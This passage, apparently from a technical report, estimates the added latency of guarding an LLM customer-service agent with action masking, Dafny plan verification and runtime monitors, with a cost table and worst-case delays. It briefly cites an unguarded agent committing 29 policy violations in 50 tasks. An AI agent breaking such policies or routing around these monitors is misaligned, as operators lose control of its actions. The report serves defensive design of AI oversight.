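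- **Plan verification.** The customer sends four messages, and the agent writes a new plan after each. A plan takes 0.53 seconds, the median planning time per turn for GPT-5.4-mini. In the slow case, one of the four takes 7.95 seconds, the 99th percentile. The budget assumes that these times include running Dafny.
- **Monitoring.** A check takes 2.8 milliseconds, as in AgentSpec's test with a code agent.
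- **Blocks.** Each block adds two calls, one for the missing check and one to repeat the blocked call. The unguarded agent's 29 violations in 50 tasks suggest 0.58 blocks per task. With a verified plan, the 12 remaining violations suggest 0.24. The slow case has three blocks.

| Method | Typical total | Slow total |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 12.0 s | 12 s |
| Masking | 12.1 s | 26 s |
| Plan verification | 14.1 s | 22 s |
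| Monitoring | 13.2 s | 18 s |
| All three | 14.7 s | 49 s |

On these assumptions, using all three methods typically adds less than 3 seconds, most of it for planning. The monitor's checks take 0.03 seconds in total, and nearly all of its delay comes from the calls that follow a block. The average total would be higher because a few plans take much longer than the median.

A different model or checker can change these estimates. With Claude Opus 4.6, the median planning time was 2.67 seconds per turn, so four plans would add almost 11 seconds. VeriGuard's monitor needs a language model to extract the arguments for each check. If each extraction took a second, the 12 seconds would double. Agent-C, which uses a solver, added 90 to 180 seconds per task in its own tests, although its timings don't separate the solver from other causes.

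Plan verification also has the longest worst-case delay. Soteria allows Dafny 10 seconds per state, and the median plan with sub-plans has eight states. If every proof for such a plan ran to its limit in the first attempt and all eight retries, the customer would wait 12 minutes before the agent made its first call. To cap the delay, an operator could set a time limit for all of planning and pass the request to a human when it runs out.
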